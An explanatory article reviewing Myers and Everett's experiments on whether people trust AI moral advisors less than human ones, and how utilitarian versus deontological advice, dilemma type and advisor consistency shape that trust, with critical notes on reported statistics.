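# Jim A. C. Everett's experiments on trust in utilitarian and deontological AI moral advisors

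## AI moral advisors and earlier findings on trust in utilitarians

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that recommends what a person should do in a moral problem. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) asked whether people trust such a system as much as they trust a human who gives the same advice, and whether the ethics behind the advice affects that trust. In four experiments with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom, people trusted AI advisors less than human ones. They often trusted either kind of advisor less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning advice to do whatever has the best overall consequences, counting everyone equally. They also expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans.

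Simon Myers works on behavioural science at Warwick Business School. Jim A. C. Everett is a Reader (associate professor) in psychology at the University of Kent. He and Edmond Awad of the University of Exeter lead Trust in Moral Machines, a research project running from 2024 to 2029. Everett specialises in moral judgment, perceptions of moral character and the moral psychology of AI, according to the project's page *The Team*. According to its page *Our Research*, the project studies when and why people trust AI with morally weighty decisions, and how doing so affects them and their relationships.

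### The artificial moral advisor

The proposal for AI moral advisors predates today's chatbots. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) began with small everyday failures, such as someone who cares about the environment but throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of, or a shopper who cares about hens but picks eggs by the picture on the box. They imagined software that would gather the facts, apply moral criteria supplied by the user, and report which option meets them best.

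Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their advisor on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how such an observer would react. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, is dispassionate, and judges consistently. Critics objected that no human fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu thought a machine could help people get closer to it. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas their advisor works from the user's own values. Its advice "you ought to do this" therefore means "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A strict utilitarian's advisor would only calculate expected benefits, while a religious user's would also weigh other things.

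The advisors in Myers and Everett's experiments differ in that each has its own ethical principle. Myers and Everett argue that a widely available system probably won't know a user's view of a dilemma in advance, and that an advisor that merely repeated that view would be much less appealing. This choice affects everything they measured, because people can disagree with an advisor that has its own principle and form an opinion of its character.

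In 2025 they called fully fledged advisors a theoretical possibility, but pointed to early related systems such as the Allen Institute's Ask Delphi prototype, which models moral judgments, and a chatbot trained on the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) goes further and describes an advisor built from several language models.

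People also take moral questions to general-purpose chatbots. Zheng, Law and colleagues, in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026), asked 695 American adults how often they sought moral advice from one, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended services more often also consulted chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples. A general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources accounted for most of this link, so people seem to consult chatbots in addition to friends and family rather than instead of them. These correlations don't show how many people ask chatbots for moral advice or whether they follow it.

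### Utilitarian and deontological advice

Most of the research uses two imaginary cases. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. Adam is standing on a footbridge beside a very large stranger, and he can save the five only by pushing the stranger onto the tracks, which will stop the trolley but kill the stranger. In the switch case, Adam can send the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one worker.

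Both are sacrificial dilemmas: killing one person would save several others. Utilitarian advice is the same in each, since one death is better than five. Deontological advice puts a duty or prohibition above better consequences. On the footbridge, that means leaving the stranger alone because killing people is wrong, even though five will die. (Myers and Everett mostly call such advice "non-utilitarian", and Everett's earlier papers often use "consequentialist" for "utilitarian".)

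Few people side with one theory throughout. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, found that 29% of one sample approved of pushing the stranger, while 73% of another approved of diverting the trolley. The doctrine of double effect, an old philosophical principle, fits this pattern. It permits some harms that a person foresees but does not intend, and forbids using the same harm as a means. The footbridge case is a means dilemma because the stranger's body stops the trolley. The switch case is a side-effect dilemma because the five would be just as safe if the other track were empty.

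Kahane and colleagues' two-dimensional model of utilitarian psychology, from *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), separates instrumental harm from impartial beneficence. Instrumental harm means harming an innocent person to bring about a greater good, such as sacrificing one person to save five in the footbridge dilemma. Impartial beneficence means giving strangers' welfare the same weight as that of family, friends or neighbours. In one of Everett's test cases, a grandmother who has won $2,000 can either buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria or get her grandson's car fixed. The utilitarian choice is to buy the nets, which doesn't require harming anyone.

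Philosophers who accept one part of utilitarianism, either instrumental harm or impartial beneficence, tend to accept the other, but Myers and Everett note that the correlation is weak among the general public. Researchers have linked approval of instrumental harm to psychopathic traits and reduced empathic concern, whereas people who endorse impartial beneficence tend to report more empathic concern. Trolley cases test views on instrumental harm, so an experiment that uses only these cases can't establish how people react to utilitarians in general.

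### How people judge human utilitarians

The 2016 experiments examined what people infer about someone from a single answer to a dilemma. In the simplest version, 195 Americans read two strangers' answers to the footbridge case. They rated the one who refused to push as more moral and more trustworthy. Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation.

Participants risk nothing by giving a rating, so Everett and colleagues added a trust game. A participant receives a small sum, here up to 30 cents, and may send any share of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return, so the participant can lose money if the partner is dishonest. With imaginary money, participants sent 63% of the sum to a partner who had rejected pushing and 40% to one who had endorsed it. With real money, and with each participant meeting only one partner,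 they sent 59% and 40%. FORRT's replication atlas lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017.

Most participants opposed pushing, so agreement with their own judgment explains some of the preference for deontological partners, but it can't explain all of it. Participants who opposed pushing strongly preferred a partner who shared their view, while those who favoured pushing generally showed no preference for a fellow utilitarian.

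The type of dilemma mattered a great deal. In an experiment with 740 participants, the deontologist's advantage in rated trustworthiness was 0.89 standard deviations in the footbridge dilemma and a negligible 0.05 in the switch dilemma. When participants chose a partner for the game, 70% wanted the deontologist in the footbridge condition and 64% wanted the utilitarian in the switch condition. A smaller preference for the deontologist remained when Adam opened a trapdoor instead of pushing, so physical violence isn't the whole explanation. People seem to object to the utilitarian's willingness to use someone as a means. However, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) pointed out in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* that the earlier work had used a narrow set of dilemmas.

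Impartial beneficence produces a more mixed reaction. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies in which 2,086 participants rated how well people who gave utilitarian or deontological answers would fill different social roles. In all four, participants expected someone who put strangers before family to make a worse friend and a worse spouse. They rated the same person higher as a political leader in two studies, by 0.42 and 0.26 standard deviations, and about equal in the other two. Endorsing instrumental harm lowered ratings in more roles. In the largest study, people who endorsed it were rated a full standard deviation worse as friends and slightly worse as leaders.

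In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested the leadership question on a much larger scale, with data from 23,929 people in 22 countries collected in November and December 2020. Participants read about leaders who took sides in current COVID-19 disputes. Some disputes concerned instrumental harm, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Others concerned impartial beneficence, such as whether to send medicine wherever it was most needed or keep it for the country's own citizens.

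On a seven-point trust scale, leaders who endorsed instrumental harm scored 3.35, while those who rejected it scored 4.95. In the impartial beneficence dilemmas, the utilitarian leader scored higher, at 4.51 compared with 3.98 for the leader who put their own citizens first. Participants also voted for one of two people to take charge of a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. Adjusted for demographics and the voter's own policy views, the estimated chance of voting for the utilitarian was 21% in the instrumental harm dilemmas and 50% in the impartial beneficence dilemmas.

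The abstract's claim that impartial beneficence increased trust on both measures is too strong for the vote. About 60% of the raw votes in the impartial beneficence dilemmas went to the utilitarian, but an adjusted estimate was 50%, an even split. The loss of trust over instrumental harm is better supported and appears in both the ratings and the votes.

### Commitment or predictability

Everett and colleagues explained the 2016 results by partner choice. People need to pick allies who won't exploit them, and someone who refuses to use others as a means signals a commitment to respecting them. The contrast between the footbridge and switch dilemmas supports this explanation. So does an experiment in which some utilitarians said their decision had been very difficult, suggesting that they felt the duty they were overriding. Participants judged these utilitarians' morality less harshly. Myers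 and Everett describe this as a reduction in distrust, but the rise in the utilitarians' rated trustworthiness was not statistically significant, and reported difficulty had no detectable effect on how much money participants sent.

Deontological judgments may also be a misleading signal of trustworthiness. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* (2018), people who gave deontological answers seemed more trustworthy than utilitarians but were not.

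The other explanation is that utilitarians are less predictable. A person who never kills is easy to predict, while a utilitarian's conduct depends on a calculation that changes with the circumstances. In a conversation that Edge published as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the worry that a consequentialist is hard to trust because "I might decide to break the rule in my interaction with you".

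The best evidence for this account comes from Turpin and colleagues (2021). Myers and Everett report that participants in that research saw utilitarians as less predictable and less moral than deontologists, and that the difference disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable. Walker and colleagues (2021) found that people prefer a predictable wrongdoer to an unpredictable one.

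One of the 2016 experiments had the opposite result. In its scenario, a wounded soldier, trapped and facing death by torture, begs his commander not to leave him behind. Participants sent 64% of their money to a partner who approved of a mercy killing and 51% to one who held that killing is simply wrong. They trusted the strict rule-follower with less money, even though that partner was surely easier to predict. But they also rated the rule-follower as more moral, and the argument for the mercy killing appealed to reducing suffering, which a utilitarian could also do. Predictability and commitment may both affect trust, but these experiments don't settle how much each matters.

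### Algorithm aversion

Separate research on trust in machines has found algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human whose performance or advice is no better. In the studies that Myers and Everett review, people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human after watching both make the same mistake, and gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came from a human expert. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people are also averse to machines making moral decisions, seemingly because they think machines have no inner experience.

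Neither body of work justifies concluding that a utilitarian AI will lose trust both for being an AI and for being utilitarian. Research on algorithm aversion gives reason to expect less trust in AI overall, but it mostly compares humans and machines on tasks with a correct answer, and moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. Bigman and Gray's finding concerns machines that make decisions, whereas an advisor leaves the decision to the user.

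The explanations for why people distrust human utilitarians are just as hard to apply to AI. If people distrust utilitarians because they would not want one as a friend, that reason may not apply to software. An advisor may be more like a political leader, whose impartiality people sometimes welcome. People might also find a program that applies one formula more predictable than a human utilitarian, or they might find its calculations even harder to follow.

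The closest earlier test was an experiment by Young and Monroe (2019) on a self-driving car. Participants trusted humans more than the AI and trusted utilitarian decision-makers more than deontological ones, and neither effect depended on the other. But the dilemma resembled the switch case, where human utilitarians lose little or no trust. The experiment could not show what happens when a machine recommends using someone as a means. Myers and Everett saw reasons for opposite predictions about that case. People might tolerate utilitarian advice from an AI because they expect nothing else from it, or they might distrust it more because it could shield the humans behind it from responsibility for the harm. To test these predictions, they had to vary both the advisor and the advice in the same experiment.

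## Studies 1 and 2: trust in human and AI advisors who give the same advice

For Study 1, Myers and Everett recruited 1,100 UK residents through Prolific, an online survey panel. They excluded 92 who failed an attention check or could not report what the advisor had recommended, which left 1,008. They randomly assigned each participant to either human or AI advisors, so no participant could compare the two directly.

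### One participant's path

Participants in the AI group first read that people often turn to outside advisors in moral dilemmas, and that AI systems can now fill this role using the latest advances in machine learning. Participants in the human group read about human experts who draw on extensive training.

Participants next considered Crying Baby, a dilemma in which enemy soldiers will find a group of people hiding in a cellar unless someone in the group smothers a baby to death. Before seeing any advice, participants judged the case on a seven-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely".

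The advisor then gave a recommendation with a one-sentence justification. A utilitarian advisor endorsed the killing because killing one person "would bring about better consequences overall". A deontological advisor rejected it because killing people "is just wrong", even when it has good consequences. Human and AI advisors gave the same justifications word for word.

Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how trustworthy the advisor was, how willing they would be to trust the advisor on other issues, and how much they would blame someone who followed the advice. Myers and Everett call the second measure willingness to adopt advice, though its wording concerns future issues rather than the case at hand. A further question, about expected future agreement, belongs with their work on what people expect from AI.

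Finally, the participant met another advisor, with a different name, who gave the opposite kind of advice in the other type of dilemma. For example, someone who had read utilitarian advice in a means dilemma now read deontological advice in a side-effect dilemma. The means dilemmas were Crying Baby and Bike, where a driver can prevent a deadly pile-up by crashing into one motorcyclist. The side-effect dilemmas were Hospital, where someone can divert poisonous gas from a room of patients into a room with one soldier, and Submarine, where someone can divert oxygen from one unconscious person to a larger group.

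### Trust in Study 1

Participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones, F(1, 1004) = 41.75, p < .001. They were also less willing to trust AI advisors on other issues (F = 64.11), and they blamed a person who followed an AI's advice more than one who followed a human's (F = 14.61). An F statistic compares the variation a factor explains with the variation it leaves unexplained, and is near 1 when the factor makes no difference.

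Participants trusted AI advisors less than human advisors, but the gap was modest. It was about 0.3 standard deviations, based on the published coefficients, compared with about one standard deviation between the two strangers in Everett's 2016 footbridge experiment. Participants also tended to rate AI advisors above the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole they did not distrust them.

The kind of advice had no overall effect on trust (F = 0.67, p = .413), because two opposite effects cancelled out. Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less than deontological ones in means dilemmas and more in side-effect dilemmas, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each case. This interaction between advice and dilemma type (F = 41.60) was as strong as the difference between humans and AI. The same pattern appeared in the answers about willingness and blame.

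Participants' own judgments followed the same pattern. In the side-effect dilemmas, 70.3% favoured the utilitarian option and 18.4% opposed it. In the means dilemmas, 42.3% favoured it and 45.7% opposed it. So participants may have trusted whichever advisor agreed with them.

### Study 2 and impartial beneficence

Study 2 had 1,030 participants after exclusions and followed the same procedure. Myers and Everett kept the two means dilemmas, which test instrumental harm, and replaced the side-effect dilemmas with two about impartial beneficence. In Volunteering, Janet has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is housebound and lonely after an operation. In Donation, Simon can give his savings to a charity that fights malaria abroad or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian advisor recommended the option that would help more people,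 while the deontological advisor appealed to special duties to people close to us.

Participants again trusted AI advisors less than human ones, F(1, 1026) = 50.07, and the difference was about as large as in Study 1. This time the kind of advice had a large overall effect on trust, F = 138.68. Participants trusted deontological advisors more than utilitarian ones, were more willing to trust them on other issues, and put less blame on people who followed their advice. Utilitarian advice lowered trust by a similar amount in the two kinds of dilemma.

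Participants did not trust advisors more for being impartial, although impartiality sometimes increases trust in political leaders. Only 21.9% of participants favoured the impartial option themselves, compared with 45% who favoured the utilitarian option in the instrumental harm dilemmas.

### Controlling for agreement

To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of agreeing with it, Myers and Everett gave each participant an agreement score. They recoded the participant's own judgment, *j*, to run from −3 (firmly against the utilitarian option) to +3 (firmly for it). Then:

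agreement = *j* if the advice was utilitarian

agreement = −*j* if the advice was deontological

Suppose a participant scores +2 on Hospital, meaning they are fairly sure that someone should divert the gas. Their agreement score is +2 if their advisor recommends diverting it and −2 if their advisor forbids it. Myers and Everett added this agreement score to their statistical models and analysed each type of dilemma separately. This let them estimate how much people would trust advisors giving each kind of advice if they all agreed with their advisor to the same degree.

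Participants' agreement with the advice strongly predicted their trust in every analysis, with F values from 208 to 392. It did not explain the gap in trust between human and AI advisors, which remained in all four analyses. After controlling for agreement, participants still trusted utilitarian advisors less in the instrumental harm dilemmas of both studies, though the difference was smaller. The difference disappeared for impartial beneficence, so people seem to have trusted the impartial advisor less only because they disagreed with the advice.

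In Study 1's side-effect dilemmas, participants trusted utilitarian advisors more because most participants agreed with them. Controlling for agreement reversed this result, with deontological advisors trusted slightly more. This is better evidence of a penalty on utilitarian advice than the result for means dilemmas. The control probably removes only part of the effect of agreement, because one answer on a seven-point scale measures a moral view imprecisely. In means dilemmas, the remaining effect could be mistaken for a penalty on utilitarian advice. In side-effect dilemmas, it would favour the utilitarian advisor, but participants still trusted the deontological advisor more.

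In the sacrificial dilemmas of both studies, the coefficients also imply that a given amount of disagreement lowered trust in a utilitarian advisor about one and a half times as much as in a deontological one. Participants who thought the baby should live were harsher on an advisor who recommended killing it than participants who thought it should die were on an advisor who refused to kill.

Some of the printed statistics must be wrong. For the effect of advice in the impartial beneficence dilemmas, the table gives F = 74.49 and p = .861, but an F that large implies a p-value far below .001. The text reports no significant effect, which fits the coefficient of −0.03. The F value probably describes the effect of advice before controlling for agreement. If so, the F values for advice in the other controlled analyses are probably too large, and the coefficients are a safer guide. In Study 1's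 main table, the p-values for blame mistakenly repeat those for willingness, so a clear effect of dilemma type on blame (F = 19.09) looks like no effect. The p-values for trust in the main models do fit their F values. Myers and Everett have posted their data and code, so a reanalysis could resolve the remaining uncertainties.

Bostyn and colleagues make a stronger case that people trust those who agree with them. In their experiment, 930 North Americans saw how partners had answered a dilemma and then played trust games with them. In the dilemma, which closely resembled Hospital, gas was leaking into a room of patients and a soldier was nearby. On a five-point scale, participants who favoured the utilitarian answer rated utilitarian partners 1.22 points more trustworthy than deontological ones. Those who favoured the deontological answer rated deontological partners 0.79 points higher. Most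 participants favoured the utilitarian answer, so utilitarian partners earned more trust overall.

That result fits Study 1, where participants also favoured utilitarian advisors in side-effect dilemmas and agreement mattered more than the kind of advice. The two experiments differ on whether a preference remains once agreement is accounted for. Bostyn and colleagues found no general preference for deontologists and no effect of whether the harm was a means to saving the patients. However, they varied only one scenario. In its "means" version, the doctor's alarm prompts an unsuspecting soldier to switch on the ventilation that gasses him, a much less vivid way of using someone than smothering a baby. Their pilot study did include the footbridge dilemma, and participants again favoured partners who shared their view. Myers and Everett describe the remaining preference against utilitarians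 in their data as small, and it may depend on the dilemma.

### Whether utilitarian advice costs AI more

News of these studies often included the claim that people are especially wary of AI advisors that give utilitarian advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* says people trust AI advisors less than humans "particularly when AI systems base their advice on utilitarian principles". Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported that AI advisors faced "even greater skepticism" when they applied such principles.

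These sentences can mean two things. They may mean that people trust a utilitarian AI less than a deontological AI, which is true for some dilemmas and equally true of human advisors. Or they may mean that utilitarian advice widens the gap between AI and humans. To support this second claim, the difference

(trust in deontological AI − trust in utilitarian AI) − (trust in deontological human − trust in utilitarian human)

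would have to be clearly above zero. In statistical terms, there would have to be an interaction between advisor and advice.

Neither study found a significant interaction in its main model of trust (p = .059 in Study 1 and p = .129 in Study 2). The Study 1 result was close to significance, but the estimate was in the opposite direction to the claim. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how much more participants in Study 1 trusted human advisors than AI advisors, in standard deviations.

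| | Utilitarian advice | Deontological advice |
|---|---|---|
| Means dilemmas | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Side-effect dilemmas | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The gap in trust between human and AI advisors was smallest when both recommended killing someone as a means to save others, the opposite of what the popular summary implies. The difference in this gap between the two kinds of advice may be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of dilemma is statistically significant (p = .010). Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found something similar for AI systems that act instead of advising, in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. Their participants judged an AI more harshly than a human in the trolley case, but in the footbridge case their judgments depended on the action and not on who took it.

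Study 2's controlled analysis of instrumental harm did find a significant interaction (p = .019), again with the larger penalty for humans. At a middling level of agreement, the coefficients imply that a human advisor lost about 0.34 standard deviations of trust by giving utilitarian advice, and an AI about 0.11. This is one significant result among several tests, so it is weak evidence that people are more lenient towards utilitarian AI, but it counts against the idea that they are harsher. Myers and Everett make the same observation in their discussion and suggest that humans may be penalised more than AI, socially, for giving utilitarian advice.

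An earlier experiment with robots gives the claim no more support. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) described a repairman in a coal mine who can divert a runaway train from four miners towards one. He asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, what to do. On a moral trust scale from 0 to 7, assistants who advised diverting the train scored 4.41, and those who advised against it scored 3.80. Humans scored 4.55 and robots 3.66. A model in which the effect of the advice was the same for humans and robots fitted the data nearly five times as well as one in which it differed.

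The mine is a side-effect dilemma, so the higher trust in utilitarian advice matches Study 1. On a broader measure of trust, participants rated robots lower than humans only when the advice was to leave the train alone, so deontological advice seemed to lower trust in robots. However, Starr and colleagues excluded 38.9% of the participants in the robot group for rejecting the idea that a robot can deserve blame. Those who remained probably took the robot more seriously as a moral agent than most people would.

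A larger study might still find a penalty specific to AI, because Myers and Everett planned their samples to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations and could have missed a smaller one. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries and reports that they trusted humans more than AI, "particularly" when the advice was utilitarian. This wording is as ambiguous as that of the Kent summary, and we would need to know the size of the interaction to resolve it. The study does suggest that the basic gap in trust between human and AI advisors extends beyond the United Kingdom.

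### What the trust ratings capture

Myers and Everett measured trust with a single question about how trustworthy the advisor was, so a low score could reflect doubt about the advisor's competence, honesty or moral character. Starr and colleagues used 16 questions that measured moral trust separately from trust in capability and reliability. Robots scored well below humans on moral trust, but there was no overall difference on the second measure. Robots that advised diverting the train scored higher than humans on that measure, at 5.15 compared with 4.66.

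Some participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of human and robot advisors in military ethics, expressed similar doubts. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others did not give the machine credit even when its advice matched their own thinking. If participants in Studies 1 and 2 felt the same, their lower ratings reflected doubts about whether an AI has any moral understanding, which a more accurate system would not necessarily remove.

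Because both kinds of advisor used the same words, Myers and Everett could isolate the effect of the label. *A moral Turing test* found a similar effect with justifications written by people and by language models. Participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, regardless of who wrote them, but had no overall preference for the human-written ones. In practice, an AI's advice will differ from a person's, and good advice can offset the effect of the label. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's answers with those of the New York Times ethics columnist. Participants found the two equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

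Live conversation can reverse the gap in trust. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person and judged the chatbot more trustworthy. The chatbots had shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, and the humans were not trained experts like those described in Myers and Everett's introduction. The result is therefore compatible with people trusting the same advice less when it is labelled as coming from an AI, but it means that trust in one-sentence advice doesn't reliably predict how much people will trust a chatbot they have talked to.

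A chatbot's tone also affects how people judge it, depending on the stakes. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China chat with either a warm or a formal, efficient chatbot before it gave utilitarian or deontological advice, according to Dolan's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026). When the dilemma involved no risk of death, participants generally found the warm chatbot more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they attributed more moral agency and moral feeling to the formal one, especially if its advice was utilitarian. Overall, they attributed slightly more moral feeling to a chatbot that accepted harm to one person to save a larger number than to one that refused, perhaps because they took its answer as concern for the people it would save. Zhang and Zhao didn't include human advisors, so we can't tell from their experiment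 whether people would read a human's utilitarian advice the same way.

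## Studies 2, 3a and 3b: what people expect an AI advisor to say

In Study 2, participants also rated how surprised they were by each advisor's recommendation, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They found deontological advice more surprising from an AI and utilitarian advice more surprising from a human (interaction F(1, 1026) = 33.51, p < .001). This pattern seemed stronger for instrumental harm, where participants especially expected humans to reject the killing, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .052).

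Myers and Everett report this result as an interaction, without the average surprise for each combination. It shows that people expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans, though they might still think both are more likely to give deontological than utilitarian advice.

Participants trusted advisors less when the advice surprised them (F = 281.73), and surprise lowered trust in utilitarian advisors more than in deontological ones. This analysis didn't control for agreement, though, and people are probably more surprised by advice they disagree with. The gap in trust between human and AI advisors was widest when the advice was unsurprising, so even when an AI gives the advice people expect from it, they will still trust it less than a human who does the same.

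Earlier research on robots also suggests that people hold machines to a more utilitarian standard. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle and colleagues asked participants to judge a robot or a human who could sacrifice one person to save four from a trolley. According to Zhang and colleagues, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally in both cases. *Ethics 4.0*, a paper on social robots in healthcare, reports that Malle's participants also expected the sacrifice more from robots than from humans.

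Surprise reflects what people predict an advisor will say, while blaming a robot for doing nothing implies a view about what it should do. People could predict that AI will be utilitarian and still wish it weren't. The evidence on blame and wrongness is also mixed. Komatsu and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues also review, found that people judged robots and humans similarly. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants condemned utilitarian decisions more when a creepy-looking robot made them than when a human or an ordinary-looking robot did.

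### Expecting to agree again

The survey in Studies 1 and 2 also reminded participants whether the advice had matched their own view, then asked them to predict whether the advisor's advice on a different moral problem would "again match" it. Agreeing with the advice raised this expectation less when the advisor was an AI than when it was a human, both in Study 1 (F = 4.70, p = .031) and more clearly in Study 2 (F = 15.15, p < .001). Myers and Everett conclude that people are more inclined to see good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI.

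Their results sections go further. They write that the more participants agreed with an AI's advice, the more they expected not to agree with it in future. That would be a reversal, not just a weaker link. But the published statistics only show how much the slopes differ, where a slope is how steeply expected future agreement rises with present agreement:

slope for humans − slope for AI = 0.10 in Study 1 and 0.19 in Study 2

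The slope for AI is negative only if the slope for humans is smaller than these differences, and Myers and Everett report neither slope. In Study 1, for example, slopes of 0.30 for humans and 0.20 for AI would produce the same result, even though both are positive. It is therefore safer to conclude that the link is weaker for AI than that it is reversed, though the posted data could settle the question.

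The phrase "again match" in the question also makes little sense to someone whose advisor has just disagreed with them, so some participants may have thought they were being asked whether the disagreement would continue. The Study 1 coefficients are weak evidence of this, since higher answers seem to go with lower trust among participants who had disagreed with the advice. If participants did read the question this way, even a negative slope for AI might only mean that they were more confident of disagreeing with an AI again than of agreeing with it again.

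### Study 3a: advisors who change their minds

People might distrust AI because they expect it to be erratic or to follow rules without regard to context. To test these ideas, Myers and Everett showed 189 participants the recommendations of three unlabelled advisors and later asked which were human and which were AI.

All three advisors began by rejecting the killing in Crying Baby, where it would save five people. Participants then read two variants in random order. In one, David would smother the baby with a pillow instead of his hand, which Myers and Everett intended as a morally irrelevant change. In the other, the killing would save a hundred people, which might well be relevant. The consistent advisor rejected the killing every time. The responsive advisor endorsed it only when it would save a hundred people, and the erratic advisor endorsed it only when David would use a pillow. (Myers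 and Everett call these two "normatively sensitive" and "non-normatively sensitive".)

Participants rated their trust in each advisor before the survey mentioned AI. They then learned that at least one of the three was an AI, rated how likely each was to be human, and picked the one most likely to be human and the one most likely to be an AI. The trust ratings therefore measure trust in moral advisors in general, and people might want something different from an advisor they know is an AI.

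Participants trusted the consistent advisor most and the erratic one least, F(2, 376) = 98.34, and all the differences were significant. Myers and Everett had predicted that participants would trust the responsive advisor most and think it the most likely to be human. The erratic advisor seemed the most likely to be an AI. The consistent advisor had the highest average rating for seeming human, but not significantly higher than the responsive advisor's (p = .756). The paper also gives p = .008 for what appears to be the same comparison, but that value probably belongs to a comparison with the erratic advisor.

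Myers and Everett identify two flaws in the design. Most participants thought it wrong to kill the baby even to save a hundred people, so they may not have thought the responsive advisor was right to change its mind. The consistent advisor was also always deontological, so either trait could explain why people trusted it. The first flaw may be less serious than it sounds, because opinion about the variant with a hundred people was probably not very lopsided. The consistent and responsive advisors disagreed only about that variant, and participants' average agreement with the two did not detectably differ (p = 1.00).

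### Study 3b: adding a consistent utilitarian

Study 3b had 377 participants and a new dilemma, inspired by a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. An armed man has planted explosives in a small company's building. If James, an employee, kills a random colleague, the man will cancel the explosion and the five others will be saved. In a pilot study of 50 people, opinion on this dilemma was more evenly split. The irrelevant change replaced James with a woman called Julie, and the relevant change raised the number of people saved to about a thousand. Myers and Everett also added an advisor who always endorsed the killing.

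| Advisor | James, saving 5 | Julie, saving 5 | James, saving 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent utilitarian | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Consistent deontologist | Don't kill | Don't kill | Don't kill |
| Responsive | Don't kill | Don't kill | Kill |
| Erratic | Don't kill | Kill | Don't kill |

Participants trusted the consistent deontologist most and the erratic advisor least, F(3, 1128) = 249.56. The consistent utilitarian and the responsive advisor fell in between. Trust in these two did not differ significantly (p = .125), nor did participants' willingness to trust them on other issues (p = .068).

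Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisors more than those who change their minds, even for good reasons. The results support this only in part, because participants didn't trust the consistent utilitarian more than the responsive advisor. However, they agreed with the utilitarian less, so its consistency may have made up for its unpopular answers. An analysis controlling for agreement still found large differences in trust among the four advisors, but Myers and Everett don't report which pairs differed. Participants also gave their own judgments after reading the advisors' answers, so the answers may have influenced those judgments.

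The comparison between the consistent deontologist and the responsive advisor supports the claim more. Participants agreed with the two about equally (p = .574) but trusted the deontologist more (p < .001). They may have valued its consistency or its refusal ever to recommend killing. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, because an advisor that changes its answer has to recommend killing at least once.

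People seemed to care why an advisor changed its mind. The responsive and erratic advisors each changed their answer once and recommended the killing once, yet participants trusted the erratic one less. They also agreed with it less, which may explain some of the difference in trust. Unpredictability probably doesn't fully explain the distrust of utilitarians, because participants trusted the consistent utilitarian less than the consistent deontologist even though it gave the same answer every time.

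### Guessing which advisor is the AI

In Study 3b, 48.5% of the 377 participants picked the consistent utilitarian as the advisor most likely to be an AI, and 38.2% picked the consistent deontologist as the most likely to be human. If participants had guessed at random, each advisor would have received about 25% of the choices, and rarely more than five percentage points above or below that. In Study 3a, where no advisor was consistently utilitarian, the erratic advisor seemed the most machine-like. People may therefore associate AI with both erratic and utilitarian advice, but more strongly with utilitarian advice.

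The ratings of how human each advisor seemed are harder to interpret because the written summary conflicts with the statistical tests. Myers and Everett write that the consistent deontologist scored highest on every measure and the erratic advisor lowest. But in their tests, these two did not differ in how human they seemed (p = 1.00), while the consistent utilitarian differed from all the others (p < .001). Both results can hold only if the utilitarian scored lowest, which also fits the 48.5% who picked it as the AI. The other three advisors seemed about equally human, so the ratings don't show that the deontologist seemed the most human.

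Like the surprise ratings, the guesses support a comparison between AI and humans, but they don't show how often people expect an AI to give utilitarian advice. Participants knew that at least one advisor was an AI and had to choose. Someone who thinks few AI systems would always endorse the killing, but even fewer humans would, should still pick the consistent utilitarian as an AI.

### Expected and actual AI reasoning

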